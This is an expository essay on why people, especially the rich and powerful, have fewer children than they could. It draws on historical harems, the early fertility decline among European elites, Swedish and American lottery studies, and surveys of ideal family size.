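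Philip II of Spain ruled one of the largest empires in the world and had four wives, one after another. *Queens and Wet Nurses* describes the long effort to give him a male heir. When his first wife failed to conceive in their first year, court doctors bled her legs to make her fertile, and she died days after giving birth. His father then arranged for him to marry Mary Tudor, the 38-year-old queen of England. She had a false pregnancy and no children. The marriage made sense as a way to gain England as an ally, but Mary's age made her a poor match for a young man who wanted many descendants.

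Betzig replies, in her papers on Rome and medieval Europe, that law and religion restricted powerful men to one wife but did not stop them from having sex with slaves and servants. She is surely right about many of these men, but hardly anyone recorded the resulting children, so we cannot tell whether a Roman senator had three or sixty. Her reply also does not explain rulers like Hongzhi, who faced no such restriction.

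Our impression of royal fertility also depends on which rulers' numbers get repeated. Moulay Ismail is in textbooks because he had an extraordinary number of children, and a sultan with five would not become famous for it. Chroniclers had reasons to exaggerate, too. The Moroccan news site Yabiladi discusses another sultan, Abu Hasan, whose huge family appears in the work of only one historian, a man to whom the dynasty had given refuge. Busnot, by contrast, had reason to make Moulay Ismail look monstrous, because he was negotiating for the release of the sultan's Christian captives. A fair test would take whole dynasties and count the children of every ruler in them.

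### What the harems were for

A ruler might have filled a harem for sex, to control women and keep them from other men, to display his rank, or to have heirs. These motives usually went together, but some things rulers did fit one motive much better than the others.

The desire for heirs explains only a limited number of a ruler's children. Suppose a king wants to be sure of leaving one living son, and each boy has a one-in-three chance of surviving, as in nineteenth-century Persia. If he has twelve sons and the deaths are independent, the chance that all of them die is (2/3)¹², or less than 1 percent. To have twelve sons he would need about 25 children, which he could have with a handful of wives. He might want more sons to govern provinces or lead armies, but beyond a certain number they become a danger to each other and to him, which is why Ottoman sultans had their brothers strangled.

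Desire for sex, and for variety in it, easily explains a harem of a hundred women. Saadat thinks this desire drove Fath-Ali Shah. It explains less well why a ruler would keep women he hardly ever visited. With 504 women and one act of sex a day, Moulay Ismail would have had sex with each woman about once every seventeen months.

Rank and control account for the surplus of women. The Inca allowances, which rose with a man's office, look like markers of rank. Oberzaucher and Grammer suggest that Moulay Ismail may have kept extra concubines to deprive other men of them. Busnot's account of his punishments supports this. Women had to leave the harem at thirty and would bear him no more children, so he had no paternity to protect, but he still had former concubines killed or mutilated on suspicion of sleeping with someone else. He also had men put to death for looking at one of his women. The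 Persian court was less violent, but it also kept out every grown man except the shah, his sons and eunuchs.

If Busnot was right that daughters were killed, their deaths are the clearest sign that Moulay Ismail was not seeking descendants. A daughter carries as many of her father's genes as a son does. Even if a rich man's sons left more children than his daughters did, that was no reason to kill a healthy girl whose upkeep cost almost nothing relative to her father's wealth. He also didn't need to free her mother for another pregnancy, since he already had more women than he could make pregnant.

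Without effective contraception, all four motives would still have produced large families, so each worked as a proxy for reproduction. A man who wanted sex with many women had children by many women, and guarding them jealously meant the children were his. High rank brought him more partners, and a wish for heirs kept him trying when sons died young. With reliable contraception, a ruler could satisfy the first three motives without having any children, and the wish for heirs with two or three.

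## Who stopped having large families first?

The first Europeans known to have limited their families in large numbers were mostly rich or lived in towns. They included the ruling families of Geneva, the highest French nobility, Italian patricians and urban Jewish communities. The demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, who brought the evidence together in 1986, called them forerunners of fertility control. Some had small families a century or more before their neighbors did. They matter to the argument from low fertility because many could easily afford more children and none had modern contraceptives.

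### How demographers detect deliberate limitation

Few people before 1800 wrote down how many children they wanted, so demographers infer it from dates. They link baptisms, marriages and burials in parish registers to reconstruct each family, or use genealogies that include children who died young. They usually keep only marriages that lasted until the wife was 45, because otherwise a spouse's early death could look like a decision to stop having children.

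In the 1950s, the French demographer Louis Henry called fertility "natural" when couples did not try to limit the number of their children, and "controlled" when they avoided further births after reaching the number they wanted (Ehmer 2011, *The Significance of Looking Back*). Couples who aren't trying to stop go on having children until the wife becomes infertile, so her last birth comes at about 40 on average. If that average falls to 35 and women's health has not become worse, many couples are probably stopping on purpose. *Age of mother at last birth in two historical populations* (Desjardins, Bideau and Brunet 2008) compared 2,226 first marriages in Quebec with 994 in four villages of the French Jura. Mothers' average age at last birth stayed high in Quebec, where couples did not limit births, and fell steadily in the French villages.

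Another test compares women of the same age who married at different ages. Suppose one 32-year-old woman married at 19 and another at 28. If neither couple limits births, the women are about equally likely to have a baby that year. If both couples want four children, the woman who married at 19 probably has them already, so she is much less likely to have another.

These tests miss some kinds of birth control. A couple who leave long gaps between births may still have their last child at 40. Long gaps can also come from breastfeeding or from a husband working away. Ehmer thinks demographers underestimated how often people before the nineteenth century controlled their fertility. Germans, for example, seem to have postponed births during economic crises between about 1760 and 1850.

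### The forerunners

Henry tried out his methods on the genealogies of nineteen old families from Geneva's ruling class. Women who married in their early twenties and stayed married until 45 had about 7.5 children if their husbands were born before 1650, and had the last at about 38. That age fell to about 34 for wives of men born between 1650 and 1699, and to about 32 in later generations. These families must have begun limiting births around 1700 or slightly earlier. More than half of couples with husbands born after 1700 had three to five children, and families of more than eight almost disappeared.

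Genevan couples usually started having children soon after marrying. Half of the first children conceived in marriage were born within a year of the wedding, and the second child usually followed fairly soon. Many couples then stopped, but others waited and had another child later. In later families of three to five children, the gap before the last birth was longer than four years in 55 percent of cases. Failed birth control cannot explain all of these long gaps. The gaps before accidental births should most often have been under about 40 months, but the long gaps clustered at 50 months or more. Some couples apparently avoided pregnancy for years and then decided to have another child.

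Other well-off groups also began having smaller families, at different times. In the city of Zürich, women's average age at last birth fell from 41.4 to 34.7 between 1580 and 1819. Among the dukes and peers of France, couples had about six children in the late seventeenth century, fewer than three in the early eighteenth and about two in the late eighteenth. Even if three-quarters of the children survived to adulthood, two births per couple would leave only 1.5 adults, too few to replace the parents.

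Italian aristocrats restricted marriage as well as births. Noble families in Venice and Milan often let only one or two sons marry and sent many daughters to convents. By the late eighteenth century, married patricians in cities such as Milan and Florence were also having fewer children. The Venetian nobility shrank by more than half between the mid-sixteenth century and 1797, partly because so many nobles stayed single.

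The British aristocracy changed later. In his study of the peerage, T. H. Hollingsworth found that families shrank in the late seventeenth century, grew again in the eighteenth, and began a lasting decline in size only in the nineteenth. The landed gentry, who ranked just below the peers, averaged 5.96 children per couple in 1800 and 2.25 in 1939.

Jewish communities in many European cities had fewer children than their Christian neighbors in the nineteenth century. Derosas (2007), in *The Jewish Anticipation of Fertility Control in Nineteenth-Century Europe*, points to their position as a minority. He finds the usual explanation, that Jews were richer and better educated and lost fewer infants, unsatisfactory because Jews also had fewer children than other groups in similar circumstances. It also doesn't explain why fertility fell earlier in some Jewish communities than in others.

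Some poorer groups also limited births early. Peasants in parts of southern Hungary were having only one child per couple in the eighteenth century. In England and Wales, textile workers' wives reduced their fertility early, along with the upper and middle classes, according to *Revisiting the Fertility Transition in England and Wales*. Marco-Gracia and López-Antón (2021), in *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data*, followed 2,510 conscripts from fourteen Spanish villages and found that shorter men, who tended to come from poorer families, limited births first. The evidence for the early decades is statistically weak, but it fits the idea that an extra surviving child strained a poor family's budget most. Cost may explain why textile workers had fewer children, but it does not explain why French dukes did, since they could afford more.

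### How couples limited births

In the Aragonese villages, where contraception remained illegal until 1978, couples relied mainly on withdrawal and abstinence, which were free and which nobody could take away. Some also used douches, pessaries and sponges. Couples had six or seven children on average until about 1900, but their descendants' fertility was below replacement in the last third of the twentieth century.

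Late marriage had a large effect too. In western, northern and central Europe, couples usually had to be able to support a separate household before they married. Brides were typically 25 to 27, and as many as a fifth of adults never married. Births outside marriage were rare in most regions. In the older Genevan families, married women in their early twenties averaged 0.461 births a year, so a woman who married at 25 instead of 20 would have had about 2.3 fewer children (5 × 0.461).

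Some people certainly thought about the cost of children when they delayed marriage, though not everyone delayed it in order to have fewer. Malthus described a laborer who lived in some comfort on eighteen pence a day and hesitated to divide it among four or five people. Writers from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century also defended contraception, arguing that sex was for pleasure, that endless pregnancies were hard on wives, and that children were expensive and often ungrateful.

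Even when couples didn't deliberately stop having children, most families were smaller than the number of births suggests. British women had four to five children each before industrialization, according to Campop (2024), but the population grew slowly if at all because so many people died young. Ehmer estimates that about half of European children died before their mid-teens, which left an average marriage with two and a half to three surviving children. The forerunners were new in having few births and in doing so by choice.

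Fertility therefore began to decline before modern contraceptives separated sex from reproduction. Determined people could already keep their families small by withdrawal, which took effort every time. Modern contraceptives later made this much easier. A duke who ended up with two children had probably resisted the immediate pull of his sex drive for years to avoid a third, when he could have had a large family without that effort.

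### When the rich began to have fewer children

Before fertility declined, richer men in many places left more surviving children than poorer men. In a 2006 study of English wills from around 1600, the economic historians Gregory Clark and Gillian Hamilton reported that the richest men left about twice as many children as the poorest. Scheidel, Skirbekk and Kohler (2006) found in *From large, wealthy families to childless success?* that, across many populations, people from higher social strata had about 17 percent more children than those from lower strata before the decline and about 30 percent fewer after it. A separate review by Skirbekk found that the advantage associated with wealth and occupation sometimes disappeared without reversing.

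Clark and Neil Cummins later used wills to date the change in England. Rich couples' fertility fell toward that of the poor from about 1780, during the Industrial Revolution. This did not show in national fertility, which began its lasting decline about a century later. In *Why Did Fertility Decline?*, Cummins (2009) found that in both England and France, wealth went with larger families before the decline and smaller ones once it began. In the French villages he studied, this happened between 1750 and 1850. Sweden followed a similar pattern much later. *Spatial and Social Distance at the Onset of the Fertility Transition* reports that between 1880 and 1900, elite families were shrinking in many places where other families were still growing.

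The rich once had larger families, but this does not show that they wanted more children. In German villages, prosperous peasants married younger women than the poor did, so their wives had more years to have children and, in some areas, had one to three more. When no couple is trying to stop having children, a difference in the wife's age at marriage is enough to make family sizes differ.

Wills and marriage records also leave out many people who had no children. David de la Croix, Eric Schneider and Jacob Weisdorf corrected for this in a 2019 study of pre-industrial England. They found that elites married less often than other people and that more of their marriages were childless. Once they counted unmarried and childless people, the elite reproduced no faster than the lower classes, and the middle classes reproduced fastest. The English wills therefore exaggerate the reproductive benefit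 of being very rich.

The same correction favors higher-status men in Finland. Liu and Lummaa (2013), in *An evolutionary approach to change of status–fertility relationship in human fertility transition*, traced 3,791 men from three parishes who survived to 50. Before fertility fell, 98.6 percent of high-status men married, compared with 85.9 percent of low-status men. If husbands in both groups had had equally large families, high-status men would have averaged about 15 percent more children (98.6/85.9 ≈ 1.15). But "high status" included landowning farmers, crofters and shoemakers, so the result is compatible with the English middle-class advantage.

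Dribe and Oris summarize a set of studies of individual families and find no consistent evidence that higher status meant more children before fertility declined. They find better support for the claim that the upper and middle classes reduced their fertility first, while farmers were especially slow to change. The argument from low fertility depends only on the claim about which classes reduced their fertility first.

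### Why well-off families stopped first

One common explanation is that parents had many children because they expected some to die, and had fewer once more of them survived. This fits rural Aragón, where mortality began to fall in the 1860s and dropped sharply in the 1890s, shortly before fertility declined. The explanation fits Geneva much less well, because child mortality there began to fall only among those born after 1700, when couples were already limiting births. In the older Genevan families, about 44 percent of children died before the age of 20.

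Better survival also could not have made up for such a large drop in births. With 56% of children surviving to age 20, a Genevan woman who had 7.5 children would have seen about 4.2 of them reach that age, more than a later family of four could have had even if every child lived. These couples therefore accepted fewer surviving children rather than simply adjusting births to keep the same number of heirs.

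Secularization may have made withdrawal easier to justify, since Christian teaching condemned sex that was not meant for procreation. This could help explain why French fertility fell so early. England was richer and more urban but lagged behind France by over a century, according to research quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, and many French localities began limiting births well before the Revolution. The economist Guillaume Blanc attributes much of the French decline to a loss of religious faith in the eighteenth century. But Geneva was still a strict Calvinist city when its leading families began to stop having children early. Secularization also doesn't explain why people wanted fewer births, and they had other ways of keeping numbers down. Wrigley (1985) argues that the early French decline had much in common with the traditional European systems of population control.

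Inheritance and dowries gave the rich in particular a motive to have fewer children. A noble family had to divide its property among its sons or find careers for the younger ones, and every daughter who married an equal needed a large dowry, so the cost of a child rose with the family's fortune. If each child takes a fixed share k of the family's wealth W, the cost per child is p = kW. The earlier formula for bounded desires, n = aW/((a + b)p), then becomes n = a/((a + b)k), and the number of children no longer depends on wealth. A couple willing to spend 40 percent of their fortune on children would have four if each took a tenth of it, but only two if each took a fifth.

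This explains how a duke could feel unable to afford a third child. To explain the timing, we also need a reason why k rose or why parents began to care more about it. Cummins proposes that parents care about their status relative to others, and that they had fewer children once doing so improved the family's chance of rising. In his English and French data, fertility fell where inequality was lower and social mobility higher. Two countries are too few to settle the matter, and inheritance law could also raise fertility. In Britain, settlements that stopped heirs from selling the family estate seem to have raised the aristocracy's fertility after a period in which many marriages were childless.

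The way noble families in Italy treated their daughters is good evidence that they cared more about rank than about how many descendants they had. Many fathers put daughters in convents, which cost less than a noble marriage and protected the family's standing, but left those daughters childless. A father who wanted as many grandchildren as possible could have married his daughters to lower-ranking men, who would have accepted smaller dowries.

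## Do richer people have fewer children today?

For most of the twentieth century, richer people in industrial countries had fewer children than poorer people. This is no longer true everywhere. In Sweden, men with high lifetime incomes have more children than men with low ones, and the same has become true of women. But the differences are small, and getting rich by winning a lottery hardly increases the number of children people have.

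### Vining's problem

In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), the demographer Daniel Vining reviewed evidence that wealth, success and high scores on aptitude tests were all associated with having fewer children in modern urban societies. He called this pattern the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of social behavior as a product of natural selection. Sociobiologists had assumed that individuals use favorable circumstances to pass on more of their genes.

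Sociobiologists could cite data showing that richer people had more children. Vining replied that these data came from people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. In the generations before and after them, richer people had fewer children, so the parents of the baby boom were an exception.

Vining's problem concerns relative numbers. Selection favors whoever has more surviving children than average, however low the average is, and he titled one response to his critics *Relative fitness is enough* (1987). The argument from low fertility depends more on absolute numbers. If rich men had 2.1 children on average and poor men had 1.6, Vining's problem would disappear, but the rich would still have far fewer children than they could, so the size of the difference matters as much as its direction.

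Some of Vining's opponents, evolutionary psychologists such as Symons, denied that people have a general drive for fitness, so they saw no reason to expect success to bring more children in a new environment. Behavioral ecologists, who study how behavior affects survival and reproduction in particular surroundings, answered that researchers should measure whether modern behavior reduces fitness instead of assuming it. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016) defend this position in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*. They cite Paul Turke's argument that comparing the places where people do and don't behave adaptively can reveal which cues their drives respond to. But they agree with the psychologists that people have no general drive for fitness, so the two camps disagreed more about whether researchers should count children than about what motivates people to have them.

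Others replied that small families might leave more descendants in the long run. Daniel Pérusse later argued that high status still brought men more sex, but contraception kept it from bringing more children. The data were also incomplete, because many surveys recorded only women's births or the children living in a household, and a man's children may live elsewhere. National registers that link children to both parents have since made it much easier to count men's children.

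### Countries, decades and individuals

People in rich countries have fewer children than people in poor ones, and fertility has fallen as countries have grown richer. In the short run, however, births tend to rise in good economic times and fall in recessions. Some studies also find that among the most developed countries, further development goes with slightly higher fertility.

None of this shows whether a rich person has more children than a poorer neighbor. Suppose a country grows richer over a century, while its poorer families go from five children to 1.5 and its richer families go from six to two. Fertility has fallen by about two-thirds, yet richer families had more children at both dates. Kolk (2022) warns in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* that findings about relative incomes within a society probably don't carry over to rising incomes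 over long periods.

Comparisons between individuals also depend on whether we look at income, wealth or education. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that children take up their parents' time, which is worth more to people with high wages. A raise makes a child easier to afford but also increases the pay a parent loses by staying at home. An inheritance makes a child easier to afford without increasing that loss. The lost pay matters most for women, who do more of the childcare.

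Education has the most consistently negative relationship with fertility, partly because studying takes up years in which people might otherwise start a family. In the United States, the best-educated women typically have the fewest children, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *A Changing Relationship*. But in recent Scandinavian generations, more educated men have more children and education makes little difference for women, according to research cited by Kolk.

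Many studies combine education, income and wealth into a single measure. Varas Enríquez, McKerracher and Montalva Rivera (2022), in *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, scored 6,802 Chilean women born in the 1960s on education, income, housing and property together. Women with higher scores started having children later, had them closer together, stopped earlier and had fewer overall. But the scores describe the women's situation in 2013, when they were between 43 and 52, so some may have been better off because they had fewer children.

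### Men's and women's incomes

Income at a single age can be misleading. A medical student may be poor at 25 and rich at 50, and a woman may earn little this year because she has just had a baby. Kolk avoided this by adding up people's incomes over their working lives from Swedish tax registers. He studied men and women born between 1940 and 1970, and included only those born in Sweden so that he could follow their whole careers, according to Stockholm University's *Swedes with high incomes have more children* (2022).

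In every generation, men's number of children rose steadily with their lifetime income. The pattern for women changed over time, as Kolk explains in *Income and fertility*. Among women born in the 1940s, those with little or no income, many of them homemakers, had the most children. In later generations, women with little or no income had the fewest, and above a certain income, earning more made little difference to how many children women had.

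The result for women depends partly on what counts as income. Kolk's main measure includes parental leave pay and child allowances, which the Swedish state usually pays to mothers, so having children directly raises a woman's measured income. When he counted only earnings, the negative relationship between women's earnings and number of children lasted longer, and it became positive only for the youngest women he studied.

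Britain had a similar difference between the sexes. In 2008, Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet reported that among people born there in one week of 1958, men with higher incomes had more children and women with higher incomes had fewer. In 2012, Julia Barthold and colleagues found the same contrast in a European sample. Both teams traced it largely to childlessness, which was more common among poorer men and richer women.

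The Netherlands may be moving in Sweden's direction. Daniël van Wijk used registers of the whole Dutch population to compare people's incomes with whether they had a child two years later. Between 2008 and 2022, high income became a stronger predictor of having a child for both sexes, though it still predicted births better for men than for women. First births accounted for the change. This could mean that poorer people increasingly remain childless, or that they wait longer to start a family. A couple who put off a first child until they have secure jobs may still end up with two.

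Sweden might also be a special case. It subsidizes childcare and makes it fairly easy to combine children with a job. Richer households in Stockholm were also already having more children than poorer ones around 1920, when the opposite was true in other rich countries. Kolk expects the positive relationship between income and fertility to spread, but he describes this as speculation.

### Why poorer men have fewer children

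Richer men in Sweden have more children mainly because fewer of them are childless. A group's average number of children is the share of men who are fathers multiplied by the average number of children per father. Suppose that 30 percent of poorer men and 15 percent of richer men are childless, and that fathers in both groups have 2.3 children on average. The poorer men then average 0.70 × 2.3 = 1.61 children and the richer men 0.85 × 2.3 = 1.96, about a fifth more.

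Kolk found a similar but less tidy pattern in real data. Lifetime incomes were lowest among childless people and highest among those with two to four children. Fewer than 1.5 percent of people had five or more, and their incomes were somewhat lower.

Kolk suggests that a growing number of people with low status cannot find a partner and so never have children. If he is right, the relationship between men's income and fertility reflects who gets to become a father more than how many children men want. Money still helps Swedish men find partners, much as status did in the nonindustrial societies that von Rueden and Jaeggi studied, but few rich men use this advantage to have more than four children.

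Income may not be the cause, though. Poor health can both lower a man's earnings and keep him single. And some men earn more after they become fathers, because they work harder or their employers treat them better.

### Cognitive test scores

Swedish men with higher intelligence scores at conscription went on to have more children, as Kolk and Barclay (2019) found in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*. Vining, by contrast, had counted aptitude among the advantages that went with small families.

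Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, found the same in Norway, using records of 953,692 men born between 1950 and 1981. High scorers started families later but eventually had more children. Among men old enough to have finished having children, the average score was higher by the equivalent of about half an IQ point when each man was counted once for every child he had, rather than just once. This small difference doesn't predict the next generation's scores, because the calculation leaves out mothers and assumes that every child has exactly its father's score.

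Childlessness again explains most of the pattern. The lowest-scoring Norwegian men were the most likely to have no children. Among men with one child, high scorers were more likely to have a second, but among men with two or more, low scorers were more likely to have another. *Do income and marriage mediate the relationship between cognitive ability and fertility* (Kolk and Barclay, 2021) followed up the Swedish result by testing whether higher incomes and more marriage could explain it. Test scores, education, income and marriage were all correlated with one another and with number of children, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

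Evidence from elsewhere suggests the opposite. Bratsberg and Rogeberg cite a 2018 review which concluded that the tendency of people with higher IQ scores to have fewer children grew stronger in Western countries during the twentieth century. They also cite an Icelandic study that found selection against gene variants associated with education, at a rate that would lower average IQ by 0.3 points a decade, and British data that show selection in the same direction. These findings and the Scandinavian ones could both be correct, because the Scandinavian studies cover only men, and other research finds that high scores go with fewer children more strongly among women. Vining himself attributed nearly all the change in IQ scores over time to the environment rather than genes.

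### Lottery winners

Rich and poor people differ in upbringing, health, education and much else, so comparing them cannot show how money itself affects the number of children they have. Lotteries come much closer to an experiment because they distribute money at random.

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Fortunate Families*, studied 76,859 Swedes who were aged 18 to 44 when they took part in one of three lotteries. The first sold tickets by monthly subscription, and the researchers compared each big winner with up to 100 people of the same sex and similar age who held the same number of tickets and won nothing. In the second, people with a winning scratch card drew their prize on live television, so the researchers compared people who drew different amounts from the same set of prizes. The third was a savings scheme that entered account holders in regular draws. Population registers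 showed how many children each person had over the following ten years.

Men had 0.056 more children within ten years for every million kronor they won, about $140,000 after tax. A million kronor was between five and six times the median Swede's annual disposable income. Men who won very small prizes had 0.42 children over the same period, so each million kronor raised men's fertility by about 14 percent. Women had 0.008 more children per million kronor, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

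The difference between men and women could be due to chance. It appeared mainly among winners over 35, an age at which many women, unlike men, can no longer easily have another child. Marriage explains part of the effect on men. Winning a million kronor raised an unmarried man's chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, from a base of about 16 percent. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that changes in marriage and divorce account for 20 to 40 percent of the extra children. Men don't seem to have wanted larger families than women did, since Swedish men and women report almost the same ideal number of children.

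The effect is tiny compared with what biology allows. A couple who had a baby every two years would have five in a decade, whereas men who won a million kronor had about 0.48 on average. There was one extra child for every eighteen of these winners, who together received about $2.5 million, enough for twelve surrogate births at $200,000 each. Even the top of the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval is 0.11 extra children per million kronor (0.056 + 1.96 × 0.027).

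American lottery winners responded even less. Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2025), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility*, used tax records for more than 888,000 people who won between 2000 and 2019, at ages 25 to 44. They compared winners of large and small prizes before and after the win, with people who won years later as a further control. Winners were slightly more likely to have a child in the following year, but after five years they had no more children than they otherwise would have. The money apparently let some of them start a family sooner, often along with getting married.

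Cesarini and colleagues put their results on the same scale as earlier estimates from the United States and Taiwan:

| Country | Extra children within five years per $100,000 won | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| Taiwan | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| United States | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| All three combined | 0.010 | 0.003 |

The combined figure is about one extra child for every hundred winners of $100,000. An older lottery had a larger effect. In 1832, the state of Georgia gave away land by lottery, in plots worth about five years of an unskilled laborer's pay. Over the next eighteen years, winners had on average 0.18 more children than losers.

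A prize of $100,000 doesn't cover the cost of raising a child, so the largest wins are more informative. Bulman and colleagues' sample included 815 people who won more than $1 million. Their average prize was $6.8 million, roughly 175 times the whole sample's average annual income of about $39,000. Within five years they had an average of about 0.07 more children, or one extra child for every fourteen winners, though the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 0.15.

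These results are hard to explain by the cost of children. If the cost of a child had stayed the same and people's desire for children had no limit, the earlier formula n = aW/((a + b)p) would predict many times more children for someone whose wealth had grown this much. Becker's point about time doesn't explain the results either, because a lottery prize leaves a person's wage unchanged and makes it easier to stop working. Perhaps the winners already had as many children as they wanted, or wanted to spend more on each child, or now had more enjoyable things to do with their time.

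Lottery players are probably not unusual enough to account for the result. The Swedish players had about as many children and as much income as other Swedes of the same age and sex, though fewer of them had been to college. The timing of the wins is a more serious problem. The Swedish players were about 34 on average, and many had already chosen their partners, careers and homes with a small family in mind. A person who grew up expecting to be rich might plan differently. However, Bulman's team found no clear sign that total births rose more among younger winners, although five years is too short to show how many children a 25-year-old will eventually have.

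The Swedish estimate for men may also overstate the effect of general prosperity. If a prize helps a man marry because it makes him richer than his rivals, giving every man the same prize would not help any of them marry.

### The very rich

Researchers know much less about billionaires, who are too few to show up in ordinary surveys. In 1984, Susan Essock-Vitale reported that people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans had more children on average than other Americans. But many people on the list were old enough to have had their children between 1935 and 1960, which Vining considered an exception.

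The Swedish registers cover everyone, including the very richest. In remarks quoted by Gaskell in *Income And Fertility In Sweden Buck International Trends*, Kolk says that the richest men have the most children and that this pattern has grown stronger. He adds that these men are more likely than poorer men to have two, three or four children, but that they don't have especially large families.

Most men in Kolk's top income group are not billionaires, but many could afford a nanny and a bigger house. Billionaires with dozens of children make the news because they are so unusual, but nobody has published a count of children among billionaires as a group that would show how unusual they are.

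## Is the desire for children satisfied by two?

The desire for children seems to be satisfied after a certain number, which depends on where and when people live. The richest Swedish men mostly have two to four children, and lottery winners have hardly more than they would have had without the money. In surveys, two is the most common ideal in most parts of the world, but Americans' average ideal was 3.6 in 1936, so our genes can't have fixed the number at two.

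### Satiable and unbounded desires

Suppose we could measure how much each additional child adds to a parent's life, leaving aside what the parent gives up to raise the child. For a parent with a satiable desire, the first child might add 10, the second 6, the third 2 and the fourth −2, because by then the parent would prefer a quieter house. In general, the nth child adds v − d(n − 1), where v is the value of the first child (here 10) and d is the drop from each child to the next (here 4). The parent keeps having children as long as the next one adds more than the parent gives up in money, time and effort.

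A parent with an unbounded desire always gains something from one more child, though the gain may shrink. If the nth child adds 10/n, the first adds 10, the second 5, the third 3.3 and the hundredth 0.1. The a·log(n) term in the earlier formula behaves almost the same way.

| Cost of each child | Children with the satiable desire | Children with the unbounded desire |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
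| 0.1 | 3 | 99 |

Both parents have two children when a child costs 4, so we can't tell which kind of desire a parent has just from their having two children. The two desires lead to different family sizes only when children become cheap relative to what the parents have.

### Ideal family sizes

Sobotka and Beaujouan (2014), in *Two Is Best?*, analyzed women's answers to 168 surveys in 37 European countries between 1979 and 2012. Six in ten women considered two children ideal, and the average ideal was close to 2.2 in most countries. Ideals had fallen toward two in countries where they were once higher, but averages below 1.9 were very rare. Young Danes still give similar answers, with eight in ten wanting to be parents, preferably of two or three, according to B.T.'s *Unge drømmer om en børneflok men noget spænder ben* (2026).

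In a July 2025 poll, reported in *Americans' Ideal Family Size Remains Above Two Children*, Gallup found that Americans' average ideal was 2.7 children. Two was still the most common answer, at 40 percent, while 27 percent said three, 11 percent four and only 4 percent five or more. But Gallup asks about the ideal size for a family in general, and someone can think three children is best for a family and want only one. Starkey (2022), in *"Ideal Family Size" Does Not Equal Desired Fertility*, warns against reading the answers as the number of children people want themselves.

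Ideals are lower in East Asia. A South Korean government committee surveyed 1,000 people aged 20 to 49 and found an average ideal of 1.76 children (The Korea Times, *Study shows gap between ideal, actual number of children among Koreans*, 2026). In Japan's 2025 national fertility survey, the average ideal for married couples was 2.18, down from 2.25 in 2021 (Xinhua, *Ratio of Japanese singles seeking marriage drops below 80 pct*, 2026). Unmarried men aged 18 to 34 wanted an average of 1.30 children and unmarried women 1.36, and about a third of each wanted none (The Straits Times, *Over 30% of single Japanese do not want to have kids*, 2026).

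In parts of Africa, people's ideal families are larger. *Young people willing to marry and have children if affordable* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a recent United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) survey of more than 108,000 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. Two children was the most common ideal in most regions, but larger families were more popular in western, central, eastern and southern Africa. In an earlier UNFPA survey, 32 percent of men and 21 percent of women in Nigeria wanted four or more children (Nater, 2025, *The "real fertility crisis"?*). These online samples probably include too many educated city-dwellers, so the true African ideals may be higher still.

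### Third children and parents' happiness

American mothers of one child are much more likely to have another than mothers of two are. According to the Pew Research Center, 22 percent of American mothers aged 40 to 44 in 2014 had one child, 41 percent had two, 24 percent had three and 14 percent had four or more. So about 78 percent of mothers had a second child, but only 48 percent of those had a third. In 1976, the figures were 89 and 73 percent.

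Whether parents stop at two also depends on the sexes of their children. In American census data from 1980, Joshua Angrist and William Evans found that about 43 percent of mothers whose first two children were of the same sex had a third, compared with 37 percent of those with a boy and a girl. Some parents evidently want a son and a daughter more than they want any particular number of children.

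Studies of happiness suggest that later children add less to it than earlier ones. A 2005 study by Hans-Peter Kohler and colleagues compared identical Danish twins, which removes the effect of genes and much of the effect of upbringing. Twins with one child tended to be happier than twins with none, but more children brought no further gain, and women with more children were somewhat less happy. Mikko Myrskylä and Rachel Margolis followed British and German parents over time and reported in 2014 that happiness rose around the birth of a first and a second child, then fell back to about its earlier level, while a third child brought little or no rise.

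This resembles the satiable desire in the example, but a parent's happiness reflects the burdens of a child as well as its value. A third child may bring as much joy as the second, but also more worry about money and less sleep. People may also want children for reasons other than their own happiness.

### Longing for a baby

If people had only a sex drive and a tendency to care for babies once born, they might have hardly any children when they had reliable contraception. Research on "baby fever" suggests that many people also want a baby directly. In 2007, the Finnish sociologist Anna Rotkirch described women's written accounts of a sudden, physical longing for a child, which sometimes upset their plans. She and her colleagues later found that many Finnish men had felt it too.

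The American psychologists Gary and Sandra Brase asked people how often and how strongly they wanted a baby. In their 2012 paper, both sexes reported this desire, women more often than men. It varied with three fairly separate factors: how much people enjoyed being around babies, how much the crying and mess put them off, and how they weighed a child against their career, money and social life. A promising job can therefore weaken a person's desire for a baby even if they find babies as appealing as ever.

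The longing for a baby doesn't always end with the first birth, since some of the women in Rotkirch's study were mothers who wanted another. It is less clear whether the longing fades after two or three children. The OECD notes that people's intentions to have more children depend on how many they already have, but a mother of three may decide against a fourth while still longing for a newborn. If people long for a baby rather than a large family, the longing might return as their youngest child grows up. In that case, many people would stop having children because of age or cost while they still wanted another baby.

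### The gap between wanted and actual children

Many people have fewer children than they want. UNFPA's *The fertility fallacy* (2025) reports a survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries, in which around one in five expected not to have the number they would like. That figure covers both too few and too many children. According to Nater, 11 percent of adults of reproductive age expected fewer than they wanted and 7 percent expected more, while 45 percent didn't know or wouldn't answer. The answers of people over 50 are more useful because their families are complete. Of these, 38 percent had the number they wanted, 31 percent had fewer and 12 percent had more.

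UNFPA's newer and larger survey found a similar gap among people aged 35 to 39: 23 percent of women and 26 percent of men had fewer children than they wanted (金羊网's *联合国报告：世界正面临辜负下一代的风险* (2026)), though some of them will have more. In South Korea, people had or expected an average of 1.07 children, but their ideal was 1.76. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Ideal and Reality in European Family Size* describes research by Sobotka and Beaujouan that leads to the same conclusion for Europe. Women in Poland averaged 1.2 children but considered 2.2 ideal.

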